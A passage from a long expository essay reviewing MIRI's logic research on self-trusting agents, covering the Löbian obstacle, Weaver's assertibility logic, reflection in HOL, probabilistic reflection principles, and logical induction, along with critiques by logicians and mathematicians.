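If the second agent has to act, Weaver uses an endless decreasing list of numbers. The first agent must show that its goal is "assertibly assertibly ... achieved", where the first number in the list sets how many times "assertibly" is repeated. The next agent's standard has one repetition fewer, and the first agent adds the missing one when it vouches for the next agent's proof. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease for ever, but any finite part of the list is possible, so assuming that the whole list exists does not lead to a contradiction. Weaver thought Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's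 constructions were clever but had a similar "nonstandard flavor", and that this was probably unavoidable unless someone changed the problem.

#### The 2025 system

In his earlier work, Weaver had kept a weaker form of release as a rule of deduction that allows one to infer A after proving "A is assertible". Unlike an axiom, this rule can't be applied to something merely assumed. He dropped even the rule in 2013 because each use of it weakens what the system can prove about its own theorems.

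*A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) restores the rule and adds predicates for truth and meaningfulness. To avoid the contradiction behind Tarski's theorem, Weaver accepts "A is true if and only if A" only for meaningful sentences. He leaves open whether the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", is meaningful. If the liar sentence is meaningful, 0 = 1 is assertible, but the system also refutes the claim that the liar sentence is meaningless.

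Weaver proves that the system is consistent, but the system itself proves that 0 = 1 is "not not assertible". He takes this to mean that we cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible, which is why he does not adopt release as an axiom. The system has no numbers or quantifiers, and its sentences are only about the assertibility, truth and meaning of other sentences. Weaver's work strengthens the case that one can reason consistently in this way, but it does not address the problem of delegation.

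The step from "justified" to "true" is hard to give up. In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic and accepts that whatever they know is true. He shows that this person can prove a sentence meaning that they don't know that very sentence. They seem to know the premises and can follow the proof, yet they cannot know the conclusion. Schwarz thinks that the link between knowledge and truth is part of what we mean by knowledge, and that the concept is subtly inconsistent. If so, Weaver's system replaces the ordinary concept of knowledge with a safer one rather than describing it.

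Another option is for a reasoner to know less about itself. *Self-referential theories* (2020) describes Timothy Carlson's theorem that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some program, as long as it does not know which one. It can instead know which program it has if it does not have to know that it is truthful. Under the assumptions of these theorems, it cannot know both, which is awkward for an AI system that rewrites its own code.

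### Towers of proof in HOL

In a 2015 paper, Fallenstein and Kumar moved the problem from theory into working software. Their proof assistant, HOL, can express far more than PA, and they needed strong assumptions about sets to vouch for its proofs. They assumed inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations, such as taking all the subsets of a set. The sets below an inaccessible cardinal form a universe in which the usual axioms of set theory hold. If those axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that any inaccessible cardinals exist.

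According to the external reviewer's summary, published by Open Philanthropy, Fallenstein and Kumar described HOL inside HOL in a way that works for any suitable version of set theory. They proved that an inaccessible cardinal provides such a version. They also showed that if HOL proves a formula assuming n nested inaccessible cardinals, the formula is true as long as there are n + 1. Their program proves results of this kind automatically.

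This works like the tower over PA. With n = 3, software that assumes three inaccessible cardinals can approve a replacement that assumes two, which can in turn approve a replacement that assumes only one. The reviewer said specialists already knew that some such layering was necessary, and that Bruno Barras had used inaccessible cardinals similarly in Coq, another proof assistant. The new parts were the connection with software that updates itself and the working machinery for towers of any chosen height.

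Fallenstein and Kumar also used this machinery for a version of parametric polymorphism. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers liked their example of an operating system that can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. The adviser thought their solution was nice and knew of no alternative, but wished they had surveyed other solutions.

### Would any finite depth do?

The other adviser who reviewed the paper thought that a tall enough tower of reflection axioms, like the one over PA, would avoid the obstacle. Alternatively, one could build the agent from modules and let it improve some of them, as long as those modules kept certain fairly weak properties. This is close to Weaver's suggestion to restrict which code a machine may rewrite.

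The arithmetic supports the adviser. A program that had rewritten itself a billion times a second since the Big Bang would have done so about 4 × 10²⁶ times, and one line is enough to describe a tower with 10¹⁰⁰ levels. Anyone who trusts PA has good reason to trust each level. The successors would get weaker, but they would lose only theorems that depend on the highest levels, and all of them could still prove that the player wins the hydra game.

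Soares replied that this missed the point, but he did not dispute any of it. He wanted to understand why the models fail at self-reference, and a very long countdown does not explain that. The adviser partly agreed, accepting that MIRI could reasonably find the easy solutions unsatisfying, and would have thought the work "somewhat worthwhile" if people were going to build agents based on proof. The objection therefore shows that the Löbian obstacle need not stop an engineer from building such an agent, but the obstacle may still be a clue to what a theory of reasoning is missing.

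That use depends on whether the lesson also applies to agents that do not work by proof. New evidence can change a probability but cannot invalidate a proof, so an agent that relies on another's probabilities must also consider what evidence the other did not take into account. Yudkowsky gave this as one reason his and Herreshoff's methods did not directly extend to agents that maximise expected utility. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched some basic tiling results for such agents in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

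## Can probability avoid the paradoxes of truth?

Agents that act on proof have trouble delegating because they cannot state, in general, that what they prove is true. By Tarski's theorem, no consistent system can define truth for all its own sentences. Paul Christiano came to MIRI's first workshop with the idea of giving the system probabilities for its sentences and letting it make claims about those probabilities. On 22 March 2013 he, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász released a draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

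### Why exact self-knowledge fails

Probabilities have a liar paradox too. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapts an example about Alice, whose insecure boss promotes only people who lack confidence. Alice can't fake a lack of confidence, so she will be promoted if and only if her degree of belief that she will be is below one half. If she always knows what her degree of belief is, it can never be what it should be. If it is one half or more, she knows that she won't be promoted, so it should be 0. If it is less than one half, she knows that she will be promoted, so it should be 1.

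A formal system can get into the same position without a boss. Write P(φ) for the probability that the system gives to a sentence φ, and P('φ') for the expression in the system's own language that is meant to stand for that number. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that the system proves equivalent to "P('G') < ½". If the system obeys the laws of probability and is always certain of its exact probabilities, Alice's reasoning leads to a contradiction.

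### The reflection principle

Christiano and his co-authors asked for slightly less. Their reflection principle covers every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

For example, if the system gives φ a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001. But it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

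The sentence G now has a consistent probability:

1. If P(G) were below ½, the system would be certain that P('G') < ½. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
2. If P(G) were above ½, the system would be certain that P('G') > ½. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
3. So P(G) is exactly ½. The system is certain that P('G') is between 0.499 and 0.501, and the same goes for any narrower interval around ½. None of this tells it whether P('G') is below ½, and it gives that claim a probability of ½.

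The strict inequalities prevent the contradiction. If the principle used ≤ instead of <, both a and b could be ½. The system would then assign probability 1 to the statement that P('G') equals ½, and therefore to the statement that G is false.

The system can place P('G') within every interval around ½ and still leave open whether it is below ½, because a coherent assignment spreads its weight over complete theories. Some of these theories contain "P('G') < ½" along with "P('G') > ½ − 1/n" for every ordinary whole number n. Any finite selection of these sentences is consistent, so by a standard theorem of logic the whole set is consistent. In such a theory, P('G') is infinitely close to ½ but still below it.

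### How the proof works

The main theorem is that a single assignment can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once. The proof starts with a consistent theory T and adds the symbol P to its language. For any coherent assignment P, we can list everything the principle requires P to be certain of. A coherent assignment Q is a correction of P if Q is certain of T and of everything on P's list. The aim is to find an assignment that is a correction of itself.

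Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists use to prove that games have equilibria, guarantees that there is one if four conditions hold:

- The coherent assignments form a convex and compact set. Roughly, the average of two coherent assignments is coherent, and so is the limit of a sequence of them.
- Every assignment has a correction. T says nothing about the new symbol, so we can interpret it as standing for P itself, which makes T and the whole list true together.
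- The average of two corrections is also a correction.
- Corrections survive limits. If P₁, P₂, … approach P, and their corrections Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, then Q is a correction of P.

The last condition also depends on the strict inequalities. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) from some point on, so the later corrections all assign probability 1 to this, and so does Q. With non-strict inequalities, P(φ) could equal b while every Pₙ(φ) was slightly higher, and the argument would fail.

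The liar sentence G shows why a fixed point exists. If an assignment gives G a probability below ½, all its corrections give G probability 1. If it gives G a probability above ½, they all give G probability 0. At exactly ½, corrections can give G any probability from 0 to 1, including ½.

The theorem does not show how to find the assignment, and there can be more than one. An example is a sentence H that is equivalent to "P('H') > ½". H is true if the system is certain that it is true, and false if the system is certain that it is false, and the reflection principle allows either. Campbell-Moore has an everyday version, in which a yoga student can do a handstand if and only if the student believes this to degree one half or more. By contrast, Löb's theorem settles the corresponding sentence about proof. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* sought a probabilistic version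 of Löb's theorem because of sentences like H.

Yudkowsky acknowledged these limits when he announced the draft in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. He called the result a "possible fundamental triumph" over Tarski's theorem, but wrote that nobody had yet shown whether it removed the Löbian obstacle. Showing this would require a version a computer could use and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. He also mentioned "whispers" of a set theory in which any condition defines a set, at least as far as probabilities are concerned. Russell's set of all sets that do not contain themselves would then contain itself with probability ½. He warned that this idea could easily come to nothing.

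### What readers objected to

John Baez posted about the draft on Google+, where users shared his post 26 times, and then wrote a longer article on his blog. One reader of Yudkowsky's announcement wrote that the interest of Baez and Timothy Gowers had made them considerably more confident that MIRI could produce original mathematics. Another was impressed, having never expected MIRI to produce anything scientifically noteworthy. A third found the work mathematically interesting but did not see its relevance to AI safety. That October, Christiano presented the result in the Logic at Harvard series, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013).

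The reader who had found the misprint in the main theorem also raised a deeper objection, that the draft did not show the system could define its probabilities in its original language. The reader suspected that the proof "might sneakily introduce a meta-language", a second language for talking about the first, which was how Tarski had avoided the paradox. The replies explained why sentences like G rule out assigning only probabilities of 0 and 1, but not how the system could define its probability function.

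The objection seems partly right. The system can express claims about the probability of any of its sentences, including those that mention probability, without a second language. But P is only a new symbol, and the axioms do not determine which numbers it stands for. The proof picks out the assignment from outside the system, and if T includes PA, no program can compute it. The result therefore shows that a reasoner could consistently have beliefs of this kind, but not how it would come to have them.

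Another reader thought the principle was too weak because it runs in only one direction, and asked whether the system could satisfy it by assigning probability 1 to every claim about its own probabilities. A co-author of the draft replied that it could not, since some of those claims contradict each other. He added that the principle implies a converse. If the system gives any positive probability to "a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b", then P(φ) lies between a and b, because otherwise the system would give that statement probability 0. He was happy to give up exact statements, noting that he never relied on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when writing code.

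A third objection was about decisions. Suppose the sentence is equivalent to "my probability is below 0.1", so that the system gives it probability 0.1. An agent can choose A, which pays 10 if the sentence is false and nothing if it is true, or B, which always pays 5. A is worth 9 on average, so the agent should choose it. But the agent may be certain that it will choose B, and believe that if it chose A, the sentence would probably be true. A then looks worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B, as it expected.

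The reader who raised this case found nothing in the reflection principle that excluded such beliefs. A second reader, who had run into similar problems, explained that the principle does not constrain what the system believes conditional on an action to which it gives probability 0. This reader suggested that agents calculate each action's expected payoff directly, without asking what would be true if they chose it. When several such agents play a game, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. This approach made the theory usable, but it also brought back the standard result that both players defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which MIRI hoped to avoid.

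### Did MIRI oversell it?

The sharpest criticism came from Jacob Steinhardt, in a comment on Muehlhauser's *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* (2013). Muehlhauser had asked why nobody had described "reflectively consistent probabilistic metamathematics" until 2013, even though the ideas behind it went back at least to the 1940s. Steinhardt replied that he found the result interesting but felt MIRI had oversold it.

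Steinhardt doubted that the result mattered much for AI, because he doubted that the Löbian obstacle mattered much. People predict their own behaviour reasonably well despite Löb's theorem. Programmers also routinely prove facts about programs, although no general method can do this for every program. He thought MIRI should at least explain why the existing tools for proving such facts would not be enough.

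Muehlhauser answered that he had mentioned the result because it was among the most important from the first workshops, and that he could not yet tell whether it was a breakthrough in logic. Steinhardt accepted that he might have read too much into the mention. He remembered MIRI making stronger claims elsewhere, but a quick search found none.

Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of the result, but thought Steinhardt had missed the point. Christiano said that no known formal framework could capture the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", although people seem to reason this way all the time. He called his own work "plausibly but not obviously a significant contribution" to the problem.

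Benya Fallenstein objected to the comparison with program analysis because the Löbian obstacle is about whether an agent can trust its own proofs, not about safe programs that have no proof of safety. A commenter who worked on program analysis added that undecidability does cause trouble in that field, and that researchers deal with it by restricting the programs they study.

Steinhardt replied that an AI could do the same, by choosing only changes to itself that were easy to check. He also said that human reasoning seemed so far from running into Gödel's or Löb's theorems that they were an odd place to start. Fallenstein was right about the theorem, but this doesn't answer Steinhardt's doubt that it was the right problem to work on. Steinhardt and Christiano disagreed about that, but both thought the mathematics was interesting and its importance unproven.

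### What academic logicians did with it

Logicians had been working on related questions before MIRI's first workshop. In 2008 the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed a probabilistic version of Tarski's scheme. It requires only that "A is true" and A have the same probability, not that they be equivalent. The ordinary liar sentence, which is equivalent to the claim that it is not true, then has probability ½, because it must be as probable as its negation.

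In 2012 Leitgeb extended his approach to sentences about probability. He built on the revision theory of truth, which starts with a guess about which sentences are true and repeatedly corrects it. Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2019) explain in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* that some sentences eventually stay true or stay false during this process, while the liar sentence keeps switching between the two. The probability of a sentence can then reflect how often it comes out true.

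Catrin Campbell-Moore wrote her doctoral thesis on self-referential probability under Leitgeb in Munich. Her interest in the subject does not seem to have come from MIRI. In the preface she credits Leitgeb with the original idea and thanks many people, but none of MIRI's staff. But according to her bibliography, she consulted the draft in June 2013, five months before she attended MIRI's workshop in Oxford.

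In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) credited Christiano and his co-authors with showing that the laws of probability are consistent with an approximate form of self-knowledge, which applies only to open intervals. She did not dispute the theorem, and in her thesis she called it interesting, but she preferred a different solution.

#### The infinite case

Campbell-Moore objected that the probabilities "badly fail the Gaifman condition". This condition, named after Haim Gaifman, requires that as n grows, the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has a given property approaches the probability that some whole number has it.

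A sentence K that is equivalent to "P('K') < 1" shows how the condition fails. If P(K) were below 1, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to K, so P(K) must be 1. The system then assigns probability 1 to "P('K') < 1", and so to the claim that P('K') is at least 1/n below 1 for some positive whole number n. But by the reflection principle, it also assigns probability 1 to P('K') being above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on, which means it assigns probability 0 to that claim for each particular n.

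The system also assigns probability 1 to something false, since P(K) is in fact 1. The error is infinitely small and may not matter to an engineer, but it is more serious for a logician because it means that the system cannot be about only the ordinary whole numbers. The defect is not peculiar to MIRI's work, since Leitgeb's 2012 construction also has it.

#### Keeping exact self-knowledge

Campbell-Moore thought the usual principle of self-knowledge was badly formulated. She restated it in terms of truth, so that if it is true that φ has a probability of at least r, then the system is certain that it does. This helps only if the theory of truth does not classify every sentence as true or false, and she adapted such a theory, which the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1975.

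Kripke's method evaluates sentences in stages, starting with sentences like "0 = 0", then "'0 = 0' is true", and so on. The liar sentence never gets a value, because evaluating it would require already having its value. Campbell-Moore applies this method to several possible situations at once. Suppose three situations are equally likely, and a sentence is true in one, false in another and not yet evaluated in the third. Its probability is then between ⅓ and ⅔. "The probability is at least 0.3" therefore counts as true and "the probability is at least 0.7" counts as false, while "the probability is at least 0.5" remains unevaluated.

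For Alice's sentence, neither "the probability is at least ½" nor its negation ever counts as true, so the principle of self-knowledge never applies to it and the contradiction does not arise. If the probabilities in the underlying model behave well in infinite cases, the system also satisfies a suitable form of the Gaifman condition.

This solution has drawbacks too. Some sentences get a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and some ordinary laws fail. For instance, the system does not give probability 1 to "the liar sentence is true or it is not". Christiano and his co-authors keep classical logic and give every sentence a single probability, but their system's statements about its own probabilities can be off by an infinitely small amount. The choice between the two depends partly on the purpose. Someone designing a decision-maker might well prefer definite numbers, while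 Campbell-Moore wanted a language that could express what people ordinarily say about probability.

The philosopher Michael Caie had drawn the more radical conclusion that someone in Alice's position might be rationally required to break the laws of probability. Campbell-Moore replied that the standards Caie proposed could also require negative degrees of belief, or different degrees of belief in logically equivalent sentences.

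Campbell-Moore's 2015 paper appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *The Review of Symbolic Logic*. The MIRI draft does not seem to have been published. She listed it as unpublished in both the paper and her thesis, and described its authors as computer scientists who believed that self-referential probabilities might play a role in AI. Specialists knew of the result, but treated it as one of several possible approaches to a problem they already had.

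That group of specialists was small. Horsten (2021) noted in a conference abstract that there was "surprisingly little work" on the subject and that even its basic axioms were not very clear. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, proposed another answer to the probabilistic liar, that a rational person should suspend judgement about it.

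## Do guarantees in the limit say anything about real reasoners?

Christiano's system breaks the Gaifman condition, as Campbell-Moore pointed out. The condition also conflicts with the more practical requirement that a computer be able to work out the probabilities. Will Sawin found this conflict at MIRI's July 2013 workshop and wrote it up with Abram Demski. MIRI made their paper public seventeen months later, in *New report* (2014).

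### Learning a law from its examples

The theorem concerns two kinds of statement. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a universal statement. A computer can check any single case, and one failure would refute it. The twin prime conjecture, that there is a pair of twin primes beyond any given number, is one level more complex. It has the form "for every x there is a y", and checking cases can neither prove nor refute it.

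It seems reasonable that someone who sees more and more cases of a true universal statement should become more confident in it, with a probability that tends to 1. Suppose a program works like this. At each stage it gives every sentence a probability, and each sentence's probability settles down to a limit. The limit is 1 for every true universal statement, and 0 for anything that contradicts a statement with limit 1. The program must then go wrong at the next level:

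1. Take a false statement of the form "for every x there is a y". It fails for some particular x, say 1,000. "No y works for 1,000" is then a true universal statement with limit 1, so the false statement has limit 0.
2. Suppose every true statement of this form had a limit above 0. Such a statement would then be true exactly when there is a positive fraction, and a stage, such that at every later stage its probability is above that fraction.
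3. This would turn every statement of the form "for every x there is a y" into an equivalent one of the form "there is an x such that for every y". A standard theorem of logic shows that no single method can do this for all of them.
4. So some true statement has limit 0.

MIRI's abstract puts the conclusion slightly more weakly, as "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" for some short true statements.

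The program has ruled out a true statement that it could never have refuted. No such program exists if its limits must also obey all the laws of probability and give every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) probability 1. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and others, had constructed probabilities that learn universal laws with certainty, and it ended by discussing how autonomous agents might approximate them. Sawin and Demski's result means that no program can approximate them. Anyone who wanted a computable method had to drop one of these requirements, and MIRI's researchers dropped certainty about universal laws.

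### Beliefs as prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) collected seventeen properties that people had wanted in a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their method to have just two of them: a program can compute the probabilities, and nobody can in practice make unlimited money by betting against them. Ten of the other properties followed from these two.

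The second property is based on a weaker version of an old argument. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that a bookmaker can take a guaranteed profit from anyone whose betting odds break them. Avoiding every such loss is too strict a standard in mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that you don't can take your money. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had asked for a weaker standard. Garrabrant and colleagues provided one by limiting the bookmaker's computing time and how much it can risk.

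"Logical Induction" describes a slow theorem-prover, called a deductive process, which by day n could, for example, have published every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner is a program that sets prices each day for shares in sentences. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 0.7. The reasoner has to buy and sell at its own prices.

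A trader is a rule for placing orders, which may depend on the prices so far, including today's. A trader is efficient if the time needed to compute its rule for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Traders can place orders without assessing whether a sentence is true. For example, a trader might only compare the prices of A and "not not A", buying the cheaper and selling the more expensive.

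Some sentences will never be proved or refuted, so it isn't obvious what a trader's shares in them are worth. Garrabrant and colleagues value the shares in every plausible world. A plausible world is any assignment of true and false to all sentences that fits what the prover has published and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Suppose each share pays $1 if its sentence is true, and a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. If the prover then publishes "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither A nor B is ever proved.

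A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Its possible loss would be limited to what it spent before the proof appeared, and it would gain 50 cents a day after that. A logical inductor is a program whose prices no efficient trader exploits.

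### How to set the prices

It is not obvious that a logical inductor can exist, because traders react to today's prices and those prices have to take their reactions into account. For example, a sentence could be true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys this sentence below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more will trade at every price.

Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must therefore do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders have access to prices only to a finite precision. Christiano made the same kind of concession when he used strict inequalities.

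The prices for one trader come from a rule that adjusts any list of prices. The rule adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys sentences only at $1 and sells them only at $0, so it cannot profit.

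The algorithm deals with all efficient traders at once by combining them into one. For example, with two traders and one sentence priced at p, the first trader might order 0.8 − p shares and the second 0.4 − p, where a negative order is a sale. If the first has weight ½ and the second ¼, the combined order is 0.5 − 0.75p, which is zero when p is ⅔. At that price the first trader orders 2/15 of a share and the second sells 4/15. Both orders come to 1/15 of a share after weighting, so they cancel out.

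The full proof has four steps:

1. A program lists every efficient trader, and by day n the first n of them are active. The algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders whenever it could otherwise lose more than its budget.
2. The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ in the combined trader. With these weights, all the copies together can never lose more than $2.
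3. If some trader exploited the prices, its losses would stay within some budget b, so the copy with that budget would trade normally and have no upper limit on its winnings. A fixed fraction of unlimited winnings, less $2, is still unlimited. The combined trader would therefore exploit the prices too.
4. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most $1/2ⁿ in any world. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the search succeeds. Over all days these gains come to less than $1, so the combined trader does not exploit the prices, and neither does any efficient trader.

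### The digits of π again

Let the nth sentence be "the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7". The nth digit would be too easy, because a trader has time to calculate it by day n. (Garrabrant and colleagues use positions that grow even faster than 10ⁿ.) Assume that these digits look random to efficient traders, so that about a tenth of the sentences a trader picks are true, whichever ones it picks.

If the prices stay at 0.05, a trader that buys 1,000 shares pays $50 and receives about $100, a gain of 5 cents a share. To limit its risk, it can wait for the prover to settle its earlier purchases before buying more. It will then exploit the prices. If the prices stayed at 0.15, a trader could make 5 cents a share by selling. The same argument works for any fixed gap, so the price of the nth sentence on day n must tend to 0.10.

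The argument is simpler for a sequence of theorems, because every share pays out. If a program can list the sentences quickly, the price of the nth one on day n tends to 1, however much longer it takes to find the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones. This one criterion thus achieves the results of both papers that the 2016 reviewers had read separately. It also covers long runs of sentences that share one unpredictable answer, the case for which MIRI had designed EvOp.

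### Beliefs about itself

The prices come from a program, and arithmetic can describe programs, so some of the sentences are about the prices. Suppose the nth sentence is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 0.8. If the price were clearly below 0.8, the sentence would be true and buyers would profit, and if it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and sellers would profit. The price therefore tends to 0.8, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

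For ordinary sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of Christiano's reflection principle. The inductor gives a probability to the claim that its own probability for the nth sentence on day n lies inside some interval. The probability of that claim tends to 1 if the value lies inside the interval and not too close to its ends, and to 0 if the value lies clearly outside. Christiano's principle had no such errors, but it used probabilities that no program could compute. A program can compute the inductor's probabilities, although the errors only shrink towards zero.

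Another theorem concerns a logical inductor's trust in its own later beliefs. Roughly speaking, on the supposition that it will later give a sentence a probability above 0.95, a logical inductor tends to give that sentence a probability of at least 0.95, even if it currently considers the sentence unlikely. The theorem allows exceptions for paradoxical sentences, where the later belief would be mistaken. Because of Löb's theorem, an agent that reasons by proof could not prove anything like this about its own later proofs. But the trust theorem covers only later beliefs, so it does not yet give an agent a way to decide whether to let a successor act.

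The drawback of avoiding Sawin and Demski's result is that the inductor never becomes certain that PA is consistent, a universal statement that PA cannot prove. The probability of that statement stays below 1 even in the limit. By contrast, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer tends to 1. If the price of "PA is consistent" also rose to $1, a trader could sell a share when the price was within 50 cents of $1, another when it was within 25 cents, and so on. The trader could never lose more than $1 in total, but its winnings would be unlimited in a world where PA is inconsistent, which the prover never rules out.

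### What mathematicians asked

Qiaochu Yuan, who had attended MIRI workshops, presented the result to a wider mathematical audience in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016), posted on 19 September 2016 on the n-Category Café, a group blog on mathematics and philosophy. He hoped the work would explain the informal probabilistic arguments mathematicians already use, such as the argument that there are no Fermat primes beyond the known ones.

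David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, had already written about degrees of belief in mathematics and given an example that ordinary probability theory handles badly. You are 50% sure of your formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the right area for a flat ring. You already knew the area of the ring but had not noticed that your formula agreed with it. If you thought there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would still pass this test, your confidence should rise to 0.5/0.6, or 83%. A logically omniscient reasoner would already have noticed the agreement, so it would learn nothing from your friend. Garrabrant and colleagues had put this problem of old evidence on their list but were unsure whether logical induction solved it.

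Corfield thought that mathematicians' beliefs depend above all on analogy, and he did not expect the paper to help much with that. He quoted the mathematician John Morgan, who said that experts had not agreed on whether the Poincaré conjecture was true until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it. Evidence for the broader conjecture then persuaded them, though none of it bore directly on Poincaré's.

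Garrabrant and colleagues admitted that nobody can direct their algorithm to a chosen question, and Corfield's complaint started from this limitation. The algorithm assigns probabilities to all statements but has no way to choose which one to work on next. The mathematician Mike Shulman did not see what this limitation had to do with a mathematician's reasons for believing a conjecture. But he thought it would be very interesting if every such method shared it, because that would suggest that truth in mathematics is "nonlocal", meaning that nobody can tell in advance which statements bear on which.

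Shulman asked whether the algorithm could detect analogies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the paper, replied that in one sense it could. He considered two sequences of hard statements about different subjects, which a program can list quickly and whose nth statements are usually both true or both false. A logical inductor will eventually give the two nth statements similar prices, except where it has found a better predictor. Shulman doubted that many real analogies could be put in this form, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. He added that if a mathematician has a knack for guessing right, some efficient program could presumably use the same knack to trade. The inductor's prices would then have to become at least as accurate as the mathematician's guesses.

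Yuan thought that how people use analogy was mainly a question for cognitive science, while the paper was about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it doesn't fully answer Corfield. Benson-Tilsen's replies are about infinite sequences of sentences, so they don't determine the price of a single sentence, such as the Poincaré conjecture, on any given day.

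The mathematicians Terence Tao and John Baez also commented, and both pointed to other approaches. Tao mentioned a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to treat the problem within complexity theory, though the proposal did not yet have a rigorous framework. Baez suggested looking at economists' work on bounded rationality, the study of agents for whom thinking takes time and effort. The thread ends with Soares asking Baez which directions he would like the work to take.

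Andrew Critch presented the result to logicians that November in a talk at the University of Pennsylvania. His abstract, *Logic and Computation Seminar* (Critch, 2016), calls the criterion "Garrabrant induction" and describes the algorithm's consequences as "asymptotic". A shortened conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), followed the next year. It leaves out the proofs and lists only the twelve desirable properties that logical inductors have. It omits the other five, which include efficiency, certainty about universal laws and the ability to direct the reasoning to a question that matters for a decision. Someone reading only this version could easily think the problem was closer to a solution than the full paper suggests.

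### Thinking on a fixed budget

One reviewer of inductive coherence had objected that probably no program could tell, in general, how close an early estimate is to its final value. Garrabrant and colleagues proved this for logical inductors. Suppose a program could name, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. You could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the sentence is a theorem, you would eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so its price would eventually be lower than a theorem's could be on that day. This would tell you which sentences are theorems, and no program can do that.

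Another of their theorems strengthens the objection. If you replace a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days with nonsense, for instance by setting every price on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor. So any finite record of prices, however foolish, is the beginning of some logical inductor's record. We can therefore infer nothing from the criterion alone about what a reasoner will believe on any particular day, and no finite test could show that a reasoner fails to meet it.

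The algorithm gives a stronger guarantee than the criterion requires. Its combined trader never gains as much as $1, and the other copies together never lose more than $2, so by any given day the copy of trader k with budget b can have won at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. With a budget of $1, this limit is $6,144 for the tenth trader and about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth, so the algorithm could misprice the pattern that the hundredth trader exploits for an impractically long time.

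Feedback can also be very slow. Suppose the prover settles digit number 10ⁿ of π on about day 10ⁿ, and a trader holds only one unsettled share at a time. On day 1 it buys a share on digit 10, which settles on day 10. It then buys a share on digit 10¹⁰, which settles on about day ten billion, so it has seen only two results by then. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose the traders in their proofs for simplicity and that cleverer ones would profit sooner, but they do not say how much sooner.

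The algorithm also needs a great deal of computation each day, because it finds its prices by trying one list after another. With 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible lists. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged this, calling the running time "abysmal" and the whole account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

"Logical Induction" defends its approach, as Soares defended inductive coherence, by comparing it with Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction consults many predictors, rewarding accurate ones and penalising complicated ones, and practical machine learning now routinely does the same. The paper expresses the hope that logical induction will supply a similar recipe for reasoning about logic. An important difference is that its traders do not have to predict anything, because they can earn money just by correcting an inconsistency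 in the combined view. The comparison shows that an impractical ideal can resemble useful methods, but not that those methods came from the ideal.

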